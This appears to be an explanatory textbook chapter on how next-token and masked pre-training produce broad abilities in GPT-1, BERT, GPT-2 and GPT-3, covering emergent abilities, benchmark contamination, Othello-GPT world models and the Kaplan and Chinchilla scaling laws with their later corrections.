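GPT-1 combined next-token prediction with the Transformer. Radford and colleagues pre-trained it on over 7,000 unpublished books, chosen partly because books contain long stretches of continuous text. For fine-tuning, they added a single output layer and rewrote each task's input as one sequence of tokens, for instance by joining two sentences with a separator. This let the same network handle natural language inference, multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification.

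GPT-1 beat the previous best results on nine of twelve datasets. It scored 72.8 on GLUE, a benchmark that combines nine language tasks, against 68.9 for the best earlier system. Radford and colleagues then measured how much the architecture and the pre-training each contributed, using the average score over eight of the tasks. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM, an older architecture, lowered the average from 74.7 to 69.1. Keeping the Transformer but skipping pre-training on unlabelled text lowered it more, to 59.9.

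"Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training" (2018) suggested that its model had learned parts of tasks such as sentiment analysis during pre-training because doing so helped it predict text. The researchers tested this by having the model attempt tasks before any fine-tuning. For sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a review and compared the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Performance on several such tests rose steadily during pre-training. This supports their explanation, although a model could pass the sentiment test by associating cheerful words with "positive", without following the reviewer's reasoning.

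GPT-1 reads from left to right, so it cannot use the words that come after the one it is processing. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) changed the prediction task to remove this restriction. In "The dog ___ at the postman", the words on both sides of the blank help to identify "barked". Simply letting a next-token model look in both directions would fail, because information about the word it is predicting could reach it through the other words' positions, and it could copy the answer.

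BERT's training program uses masked prediction, in which it picks 15% of the input tokens at random and trains the model to recover them. As with next-token prediction, the text provides the answers. The program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a special marker and 10% with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. If it always used the marker, the model would learn to rely on a symbol that never appears during fine-tuning. The program also creates a second task, in which the model predicts whether two passages were consecutive in the original text or one was picked at random.

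BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE. The next table gives scores on four GLUE tasks for BERT, GPT-1, and GPT-1's network trained only on the labelled examples. The CoLA score, for judging whether sentences are grammatical, is a correlation multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Labelled examples | No pre-training | GPT-1 | BERT (large) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI (inference) | 392,000 | 75.7 | 81.8 | 86.3 |
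| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 84.0 | 91.3 | 94.9 |
| CoLA (grammar) | 8,500 | 18.9 | 45.4 | 60.5 |
| RTE (inference) | 2,500 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 70.1 |

Pre-training helped on every task, though GPT-1's score on RTE was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. BERT's lead over GPT-1 had several causes. The large version had 340 million parameters, about three times as many as GPT-1. Devlin and colleagues also trained a smaller version to match GPT-1 in size. It still did better than GPT-1 on all four tasks, but it had learned from Wikipedia as well as books, a total of 3.3 billion words. The MultiNLI scores also need some caution because Gururangan and colleagues had found shortcuts in that dataset.

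Fine-tuning took little computation compared with pre-training. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results in at most an hour on one of Google's cloud AI processors, starting from the pre-trained model. A drawback of masked prediction was that the model learned from only 15% of the tokens in each pass through the text, while next-token prediction uses nearly all of them. Masked prediction also suits filling gaps better than writing continuous text.

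BERT and GPT-1 still needed a labelled dataset and a separately fine-tuned copy of the model for each task. OpenAI kept next-token prediction as the training objective for the much larger GPT-2 and GPT-3, and tested how much these models could do without task-specific labelled datasets or fine-tuning.

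## Evidence that predicting text produces broad capabilities

BERT and GPT-1 learned each task from labelled examples, so their scores reflected both pre-training and those examples. Researchers can isolate the effect of pre-training by testing a model on tasks for which it has had no labels. They can also look inside a model for information that helps it predict text but was not itself a training target.

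### A sentiment detector inside a review predictor

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained an LSTM to predict the next byte (usually a single letter) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The training data did not include labels showing which reviews were favourable. After a month of training, the researchers used the model's running memory, a list of 4,096 numbers, as the input to simple sentiment classifiers. The classifiers relied heavily on one of those numbers, which rose as the model read praise and fell as it read complaints.

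With that one number and a cut-off between positive and negative, they classified 92.3% of IMDb film reviews correctly. Using all 4,096 numbers raised this only to 92.9%. Dai and Le's network, which was fine-tuned on the labelled reviews, had scored about 92.8%.

The model also used this number when it generated text. When the researchers fixed it at its positive extreme, the model wrote enthusiastic reviews, and at the negative extreme it wrote complaints, though these sometimes included a kind sentence. The model probably learned to track the reviewer's mood because pleased and angry reviewers go on to use different words, so tracking it lowers the model's loss.

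The ability was narrow, however. On 598,000 Yelp reviews of businesses, a classifier built on the model's memory hardly improved after its first ten or so labelled examples. Its final accuracy was 95.2%, slightly below the 95.6% of a simple phrase-counting classifier. The model also did poorly at judging how closely two picture captions were related. Radford and colleagues attributed much of this to training the model only on product reviews.

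### GPT-2 and tasks without fine-tuning

OpenAI trained GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters, on far more varied text, taken from millions of web pages (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019). *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) gives the total as 40 gigabytes.

The researchers then tested GPT-2 on established tasks without fine-tuning it. For CoQA, a set of conversational questions about short passages, they gave the model a passage and the questions as ordinary text and let it continue. Its answers scored 55 out of 100 on F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one. GPT-2 matched or beat three of the four baseline systems without using any of the dataset's 127,000 training examples.

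The web contains passages followed by questions and answers, articles followed by summaries, and foreign phrases followed by translations. To predict what comes next on such pages, a model has to do some of the work of answering, summarizing and translating. Even a little of this text can be enough for a model to learn from. OpenAI filtered GPT-2's training text to keep only English, but about 10 megabytes of French got through, and the model could translate between the two languages to some extent.

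Scores rose by a roughly similar amount with each doubling of model size, but they were still low. GPT-2 correctly answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and by 2020 its CoQA score was more than 35 points behind that of the best fine-tuned system.

### GPT-3 and few-shot prompting

GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2. Its developers tested it mainly by few-shot prompting, in which the model's input contains solved examples of a task followed by a new case to complete. They usually gave between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once. They also tested it with one example, and with an instruction but no examples. The model's parameters didn't change during these tests, so anything it learned from the examples in one prompt didn't carry over to the next.

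The table compares some of the results in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with those of the best fine-tuned systems of the time. SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC scores are F1, and the rest are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | No examples | One example | Many examples | Best fine-tuned system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions (general knowledge) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
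| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 59.5 | 65.4 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| Removing symbols from a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | – |
| RACE, high school (reading exams) | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 |
| QuAC (questions in a dialogue) | 41.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 | 74.4 |

The system that scored 68.0 on TriviaQA could look up passages in a collection of 21 million documents, while GPT-3 had to answer from its parameters alone. The examples in GPT-3's prompt answered other questions, so the facts must have come from pre-training. The examples probably helped mostly by showing what kind of answer was wanted. They helped far more on WebQuestions, perhaps because its questions or expected answers had an unusual style.

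The word puzzles are better evidence that GPT-3 could pick up a task from its prompt. In the puzzle in the table, the model had to recover a word such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". It rarely succeeded without examples, and such puzzles are unlikely to have been common in its training text. Even so, OpenAI's researchers left open whether, in general, a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one it has already seen in training. GPT-3 couldn't reverse the letters of a word, with or without examples. It reads text as tokens that usually span several letters, which makes all of these puzzles harder for it.

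OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Scores on most tasks rose fairly smoothly with size, and the larger versions also tended to gain more from examples in the prompt. The LAMBADA test asks a model to supply the last word of a passage. Showing several examples in a fill-in-the-blank format lowered the smallest version's accuracy but raised the largest version's from 76.2% to 86.4%.

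GPT-3 remained weak at comparing two pieces of text. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, about the same as chance. On ANLI, an inference dataset whose examples people wrote to defeat language models, all the smaller versions scored at chance, and the full-size model began to beat chance only in the hardest round. On QuAC, a dataset of questions asked in dialogue, GPT-3 did worse than a system built on ELMo. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" suggests that reading only from left to right might be partly to blame, since BERT-style models, which use the text on both sides of a word, tended to do well on this kind of task after fine-tuning.

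### Smooth progress and sudden jumps

GPT-3's arithmetic improved much less smoothly. The version with 13 billion parameters solved about half of the two-digit additions and subtractions, and under 10% of every harder type of problem. The version with 175 billion solved all the two-digit additions, 80.2% of the three-digit additions and 94.2% of the three-digit subtractions.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected examples of abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have. They called these abilities emergent and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. If that is right, a developer can't know everything a larger model will be able to do before training it.

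Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. Suppose a problem has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. An all-or-nothing test gives credit only if every digit is right, which happens with probability p¹⁰. In the table, each model is larger than the one above it and ten percentage points more accurate on single digits.

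| Chance of getting each digit right | Digits right out of ten, on average | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 7 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 8 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 34.9% |
| 100% | 10 | 100% |

The middle column rises steadily, while the last column stays near zero for three models and then rises sharply. On a test of 100 problems, the first model would probably get none right and appear to have no ability. In real arithmetic, errors in different digits aren't independent, because one missed carry can make several digits wrong, but the same kind of effect occurs.

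When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong digits, the jumps mostly became gradual slopes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), summarizing their results, contrasts the sharp jumps in exact-match accuracy with the smooth curves of the underlying loss and token probabilities. GPT-3's results are also weaker evidence of suddenness because OpenAI trained no models between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a more than tenfold gap.

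This reply doesn't dispose of the practical worry. Someone who uses a model for accounts needs the whole number to be right, and for that person the ability really does arrive late and fast. A smooth measure helps with forecasting only if somebody chooses it in advance and knows how it relates to the result people care about. (Scaling laws predict the loss, which leaves this second step to be worked out.)

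Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, points to training runs that differ only in their random starting values, yet split into a group that has the ability and a group that lacks it. The average over many runs rises gradually because a growing share of them succeed, but no single model improves gradually. It is fair to conclude that the scoring explains many of the reported jumps and that each remaining case needs its own check.

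### Test questions in the training text

Training text collected from the web may contain the questions and answers from the tests used to evaluate a model. OpenAI tried to remove such overlaps from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. So its researchers marked every test example that shared a run of 13 words with the training text, then compared the model's score on the remaining examples with its score on the full set.

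This method flagged more than half of the examples in a quarter of the benchmarks, yet most scores hardly changed on the clean examples. Many flagged examples were harmless. For SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC, for instance, GPT-3's training text contained the passages, but in every case the researchers inspected, it did not contain the questions and answers. The results for two benchmarks were more concerning. On PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge, the score fell by 3 percentage points on the clean examples. For the Winograd schemas, which test what a pronoun refers to, the researchers found 132 of the 273 items in the training text.

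The researchers acknowledged that the clean examples in the comparison might happen to be easier, which would hide the benefit of memorisation. The method can also miss a question that appears on the web in different words.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a search of GPT-3's training text for the three-digit arithmetic problems in its test. The search found 17 of the 2,000 additions and two of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 also tended to make the mistakes a person makes when doing a sum, such as forgetting to carry a one. A memorised table can't account for these results, but they don't show what procedure the model followed.

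Writing new questions is a more direct test for contamination. GSM8K is a widely used set of school-level maths word problems with public questions and answers. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a matching set that researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote and kept private. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned higher probability to the text of GSM8K, as would be expected if they had memorised it. The strongest models did about equally well on both sets. Contamination had therefore inflated some published scores, but it could not explain why the best models solved these problems. The new problems are still only a mild test of reasoning, because a model may have seen thousands of similar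 ones in training.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

One way to test a model further from its training data is to leave out everything written after a certain date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a base model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. By the 6ND rule, that took about 2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a fifteenth of GPT-3's training compute. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and training compute.

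Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so the models trained on the old text had to learn to program from the prompt. They and the modern models attempted HumanEval, a set of short exercises in the programming language Python, with other Python functions in the prompt as examples. Each model had 100 attempts at every exercise, which counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained on old text solved far fewer exercises than the modern ones, but the number they solved rose slowly with training compute.

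In its best-known success, talkie was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and was asked to write the function that decoded it. It copied the code and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had some grasp of inverse functions. They may be right, but with 100 attempts a model could also make the right one-character change by luck. All of talkie's correct answers were single lines or small changes to code in the prompt. The experiment is evidence that a model of talkie's scale can generalise, but only weakly, to an activity its training text did not cover.

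The model and its modern twin did about equally well on core tests of language understanding and working with numbers. The twin was well ahead on tests of knowledge, but removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Some of the remaining gap may come from errors in the scanned text. In a separate experiment, training on old texts transcribed by standard software was only 30% as efficient as training on versions transcribed by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

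Some text from after the cut-off also got into the training data. The model could give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, which probably came from later introductions to old books or from misdated documents. Programming text could have got in the same way, though the model's poor results suggest that little of it did.

### The board inside Othello-GPT

A model that does well on new questions might still be relying on surface statistics without representing what the text is about. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands and learns the patterns in the messages well enough to join in. It cannot help when one islander describes an attacking bear and asks how to make a weapon from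 some sticks, because it has never connected the words with actual sticks or bears.

Researchers can use games to test part of this argument, because they know a game's "world" exactly and can hide it completely from a model. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) used Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. The researchers trained a small GPT-style model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens such as "A4", and the model had to predict the next one. The researchers never gave it the board or the rules, or even the information that A4 is next to A5.

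On new games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for the board inside the model. A probe is a small separate classifier trained to predict something from the model's internal numbers, in this case whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26% wrong on a copy of the model with random parameters, so the probe was not simply working out the board itself from the list of moves.

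A model might carry such information without using it, so the researchers edited it. They adjusted the model's internal numbers until the probe reported a different state for one square, such as black instead of white, and then let the model continue. If it was using the board, its predictions should now fit the altered position. They did, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, where the model could not have been relying on remembered positions.

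Simple linear probes, which only add up weighted numbers, had failed to find the board, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model records discs as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black or white, so the same disc switches category every turn. With these categories, a linear probe got up to 99.6% of squares right. The researchers could also flip a disc by adding a single vector to the model's internal numbers, much like the arithmetic on words in word2vec. This left 0.10 errors per position.

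They also found that the model's internal representation of the board only partly explained how it chose moves. From about the middle of the game, the model often identified the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the internal board still changed the model's moves late in the game, which suggests that it used both the board and simpler rules.

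In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy. The result is therefore not limited to one small network.

Othello-GPT is strong evidence that predicting sequences can produce more than surface statistics. We can infer much less from it about how well a chatbot represents the real world. A list of Othello moves completely determines the board, and the model had millions of error-free games to learn from. Ordinary text leaves out most of the situation it describes, and some of it is false.

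### LeCun's objection to learning from text alone

Yann LeCun has argued for years that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence because text teaches them too little about the physical world. In a 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, he gave the example of an object on a table, which moves with the table if you push it. He thought this was too obvious for anyone to write down, so no language model of any size would learn it from text. GPT-3's developers did report that it had trouble with questions of this sort, such as whether cheese would melt in a fridge.

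Later chatbots answer questions like these correctly, which counts against the specific prediction. Their success is weak evidence about text prediction, though, because they were also trained in other ways and LeCun's example has been on the web since he gave it.

He has also compared the amount of data a child sees with the amount of text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry around 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes by eye, roughly as much as all the training text. Counting bytes probably overstates how much there is to learn from vision, since one moment usually looks much like the next. People who are blind from birth also learn to reason and to talk about the world, although they can touch and move things, which a text predictor cannot.

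Another of his arguments uses the same formula as the ten-digit sums. If each token has a small chance e of taking an answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1% and an answer of 1,000 tokens, that is 37%. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that the model can't recover from an error. The formula doesn't apply to a model that can notice a mistake and go back to correct it, and training can also reduce e.

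None of these replies shows that text alone would be enough for human-level intelligence, which includes acting in the physical world and planning over long periods. This is also getting harder to test, because leading developers now train on images as well as text and add reinforcement learning. We therefore can't directly infer from their systems' successes or failures what text prediction could do by itself.

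### Why current benchmark scores are different evidence

The versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 in these experiments were base models, so their results came from pre-training plus whatever the researchers put in the prompt. A current chatbot's score on a mathematics or programming test also reflects training on demonstrations and human preferences, reinforcement learning, and the computation it uses while answering. Researchers still dispute whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or brings out ones the base model already had, and a single score for the finished system can't settle the question.

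Testing today's base models with few-shot prompts would avoid only part of this problem. Modern pre-training text contains synthetic data and a lot of chatbot output from the web, so a base model can learn the behaviour of post-trained models from pre-training alone.

Levine and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they tried to turn talkie into a conversation partner without giving it modern habits. They fine-tuned it on instructions and answers drawn from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, then used reinforcement learning with a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judging its answers. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, with no change to the pre-training. An earlier version, with 7 billion parameters, wrote listicles after the reinforcement learning.

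## Scaling laws: how model size, data and computation combine

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. The largest training runs cost too much to repeat, so developers have to choose the model size and the amount of text in advance. They do this with scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its number of parameters, the amount of data or the training compute.

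### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Most scaling laws use power laws, which have this form:

loss = a × x^(−b)

Here x is an input, such as the number of training tokens, and a and b are constants. Taking logarithms turns the formula into log(loss) = log a − b × log x, which is a straight line with slope −b. Researchers train many small models, plot their losses on logarithmic axes, fit a line to the points, and extend it to predict the loss of a model they have not yet trained. Ten times as much data halves the loss if b is 0.3 and lowers it by 15% if b is 0.07, whatever the starting amount.

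Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, tested this in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. The team, at the Chinese company Baidu, trained versions of leading models in each field on subsets of a dataset, each about twice the size of the one before. For each subset, they searched for the model size that did best on a fixed set of held-out examples. The experiments used about 50 years of graphics-card time.

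In every field, some of the points lay close to a straight line, but the slopes differed. The exponent b was about 0.07 for predicting words, 0.13 for translation, and 0.3 for speech and images. Ten times as much data therefore cut the loss of a language model by about 14%, but roughly halved the share of images that a classifier got wrong. Most earlier theory had predicted an exponent of 0.5 or 1, and nobody could explain the lower values. For word prediction, two quite different network designs gave almost the same slope.

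The lines don't continue forever in either direction. With fewer than about 25 images per category, an image classifier did no better than chance. With enough data, the error must level off, because some labels are wrong and some words are impossible to predict.

Some of the larger language models did worse than the line predicted. Hestness and colleagues closed much of this gap by changing the batch size (the amount of data used in each training step) and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. A scaling law therefore describes models trained with particular settings. If those settings suit large models better than small ones, or the reverse, the line will have the wrong slope.

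### Kaplan and colleagues: larger models first

Kaplan and colleagues fitted scaling laws to Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found one power law for each input, which applies when the other inputs are plentiful:

- For N parameters, loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076.
- For D tokens of data, loss = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095.
- For training compute C, used as efficiently as possible, the loss is proportional to C^(−0.050).

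Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the data by 6%, and doubling the compute by 3%.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) worked out how to divide a growing compute budget, C, between model size and data. The best model size grew in proportion to C^0.73 and the amount of data in proportion to C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens.

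Kaplan and colleagues wrote that "big models may be more important than big data," even though the exponent for data is larger than the one for parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that larger models need fewer tokens to reach a given loss. Kaplan's team therefore recommended training very large models and stopping long before their loss levelled off.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" notes that its power laws must eventually fail, because they predict a loss that falls towards zero and no model can predict text perfectly. Beyond around 10²⁴ FLOP, about three times GPT-3's training compute, the paper's law for compute predicts a lower loss than its law for data allows. The paper warns that this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

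Over the next two years, developers mostly increased model size. After GPT-3, DeepMind built Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, and Microsoft and Nvidia built Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion. Both models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, no more than GPT-3.

### Chinchilla: equal growth

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reached a different conclusion. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

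"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports an analysis in which models of several sizes were trained at each of nine compute budgets. The smallest models had too few parameters, and the largest used up the budget before they had processed enough text. For each budget, the losses plotted against model size formed a valley, with the best size at the bottom. As the compute budget C grew, the best size rose in proportion to C^0.49 and the number of training tokens in proportion to C^0.51. A second method, based on the lowest loss reached at each level of compute, gave exponents of 0.50 for both.

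With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore use about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as many tokens. In practice, this meant training on about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times as many as were used to train it.

Their third method was to fit a single formula to all the runs:

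L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- E is the unavoidable loss, which even a perfect predictor would have.
- A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters. It shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. It shrinks as the model learns from more text.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

Combining the formula with C ≈ 6ND gives the best split of any compute budget between parameters and tokens. At that split, 1% more parameters would lower the loss as much as 1% more tokens, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best number of tokens per parameter hardly changes with the budget if α and β are nearly equal, which is roughly what the experiments show.

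### Gopher against Chinchilla

The DeepMind team tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, which had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, on more than four times as many tokens. The 6ND rule gives 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. The table shows the two models' losses, calculated from the published constants.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
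| Tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Extra loss from limited size (A/N^α) | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Extra loss from limited data (B/D^β) | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited training data added about five times as much to its loss as its limited size did. Training it on 1% more tokens would have lowered its loss about four times as much as giving it 1% more parameters.

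The predicted difference was only about 0.06, but the difference in test scores was large. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of 62 tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

Only part of this gain came from the new split, because the developers also trained Chinchilla with an improved version of the procedure that adjusts the parameters, changed how text was divided into tokens, and slightly altered the mix of sources. They had only these two comparable runs at large scale, but a smaller experiment better isolated the effect of the split. Using 10²¹ FLOP for each model and networks of the same proportions, they trained one model with 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size they recommended, and one with 4.7 billion, close to the size predicted by Kaplan and colleagues' law. The smaller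 model finished with the lower loss.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that their results differed from those of Kaplan and colleagues because of the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually reduce the learning rate over a training run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every model, regardless of when its training stopped. Two later studies found that the schedule was not the main cause of the difference.

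Kaplan and colleagues overestimated how fast the best model size grows with computation, partly because they left out embedding parameters, the ones that turn tokens into numbers. These can be half of the total in a model with around 20 million parameters, but they are a tiny share in a large model. The count without them therefore rises faster than the full count as models grow.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* tested this by starting from Chinchilla's formula, leaving out the embedding parameters, and simulating models in the size range Kaplan and colleagues had studied. The exponent for model size was between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. The researchers also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

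In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues repeated the original experiment and corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent for model size after each correction, on one of their two text collections.

| Set-up | Exponent |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
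| Counting the computation in the final layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warm-up | 0.50 |

Training begins with a warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan and colleagues used a warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models should have finished training by about then, so the long warm-up made them process extra text. They therefore seemed to need more data than they did, so the need for data seemed to grow only slowly with scale. The batches were also so large that small models took only a few hundred training steps.

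The reproduction starts at an exponent of 0.84, not 0.73, because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and reached 0.73 only after adjusting for their batch size. That adjustment probably removed some of the tuning problem, so the way they counted parameters explains more of the remaining gap. The two studies are therefore fairly consistent, and both support Chinchilla's finding that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) extrapolates that switching to equal growth made training about 3.7 times as efficient by 2023.

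### Errors in Chinchilla's constants

Chinchilla's published formula also conflicts with the team's other two methods. It implies that the best ratio at Chinchilla's scale is about 70 tokens per parameter, while those methods supported the 20 the team used.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, looked for the cause. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 training runs from a published chart by reading the position and colour of each dot. When they fitted the same formula to these runs, they got different constants:

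L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" found two mistakes in the Chinchilla paper. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a typical run of 100 billion tokens. Chinchilla's researchers had also averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up, so the fitting program stopped before it reached the best constants. One of the lead researchers confirmed this second mistake, which also explained why the paper gave the exponent for model size as between 0.454 and 0.455. Justifying a range that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

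The corrected formula gives a best ratio of around 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. It predicts a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a gap about half as large as the original formula predicted. The recommendation to train smaller models on more text still holds, but the predicted losses depend heavily on the formula's constants.

### What happens when one input stays fixed

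The next table uses the corrected constants to compare two ways of making a model larger. In the middle column, the amount of text stays at 300 billion tokens. In the last column, it grows in proportion to the model's size.

| Parameters | Loss with 300 billion tokens | Loss with 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion | 2.20 | 2.31 |
| 28 billion | 2.06 | 2.03 |
| 280 billion | 2.00 | 1.91 |
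| 2.8 trillion | 1.97 | 1.86 |

If the amount of training text is fixed, each tenfold increase in model size helps less than half as much as the one before, and the loss can never fall below 1.95. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 40 times as many as Chinchilla, would only match Chinchilla's loss, and training it would take almost nine times as much compute. Adding text to a model of fixed size also has a limit, and the loss of the model with 2.8 billion parameters could not fall below 2.07 even with unlimited text.

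With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less text. More compute improves results as predicted only if there is enough text to go with it. Even when model size and text grow in balance, the gains shrink, as the last column shows, where each row takes 100 times as much compute as the one above.

### Why developers train small models for longer

Chinchilla's ratio gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training compute, but it does not account for the compute needed to use the model afterwards. Running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, so a model with half as many parameters needs about half as much compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues already listed lower compute use after training, and the ability to run on smaller hardware, among Chinchilla's advantages over Gopher.

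By the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens instead of 1.4 trillion to match Chinchilla's predicted loss. Training it would take 30% more compute, or about 1.8 × 10²³ extra FLOP. Once trained, it would use 70 billion fewer operations per token than Chinchilla, so the savings would offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens. A popular chatbot can process that many, especially if it writes out long reasoning before each answer.

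Researchers call this overtraining, though the term doesn't imply a mistake. Developers need much more training compute if they make the model too small. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need about 29 trillion tokens and over five times the training compute to reach the same loss, and a model below about 11 billion parameters could not reach it with any amount of text.

Developers of small models often accept a higher loss in return for a model that is cheap to run or fits on a phone. Alibaba trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 21,000 tokens per parameter, roughly a thousand times Chinchilla's ratio. According to the formula, a much larger model trained on far less text would reach a lower loss with the same compute, but users would pay more for every answer.

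### Predictions outside the fitted range

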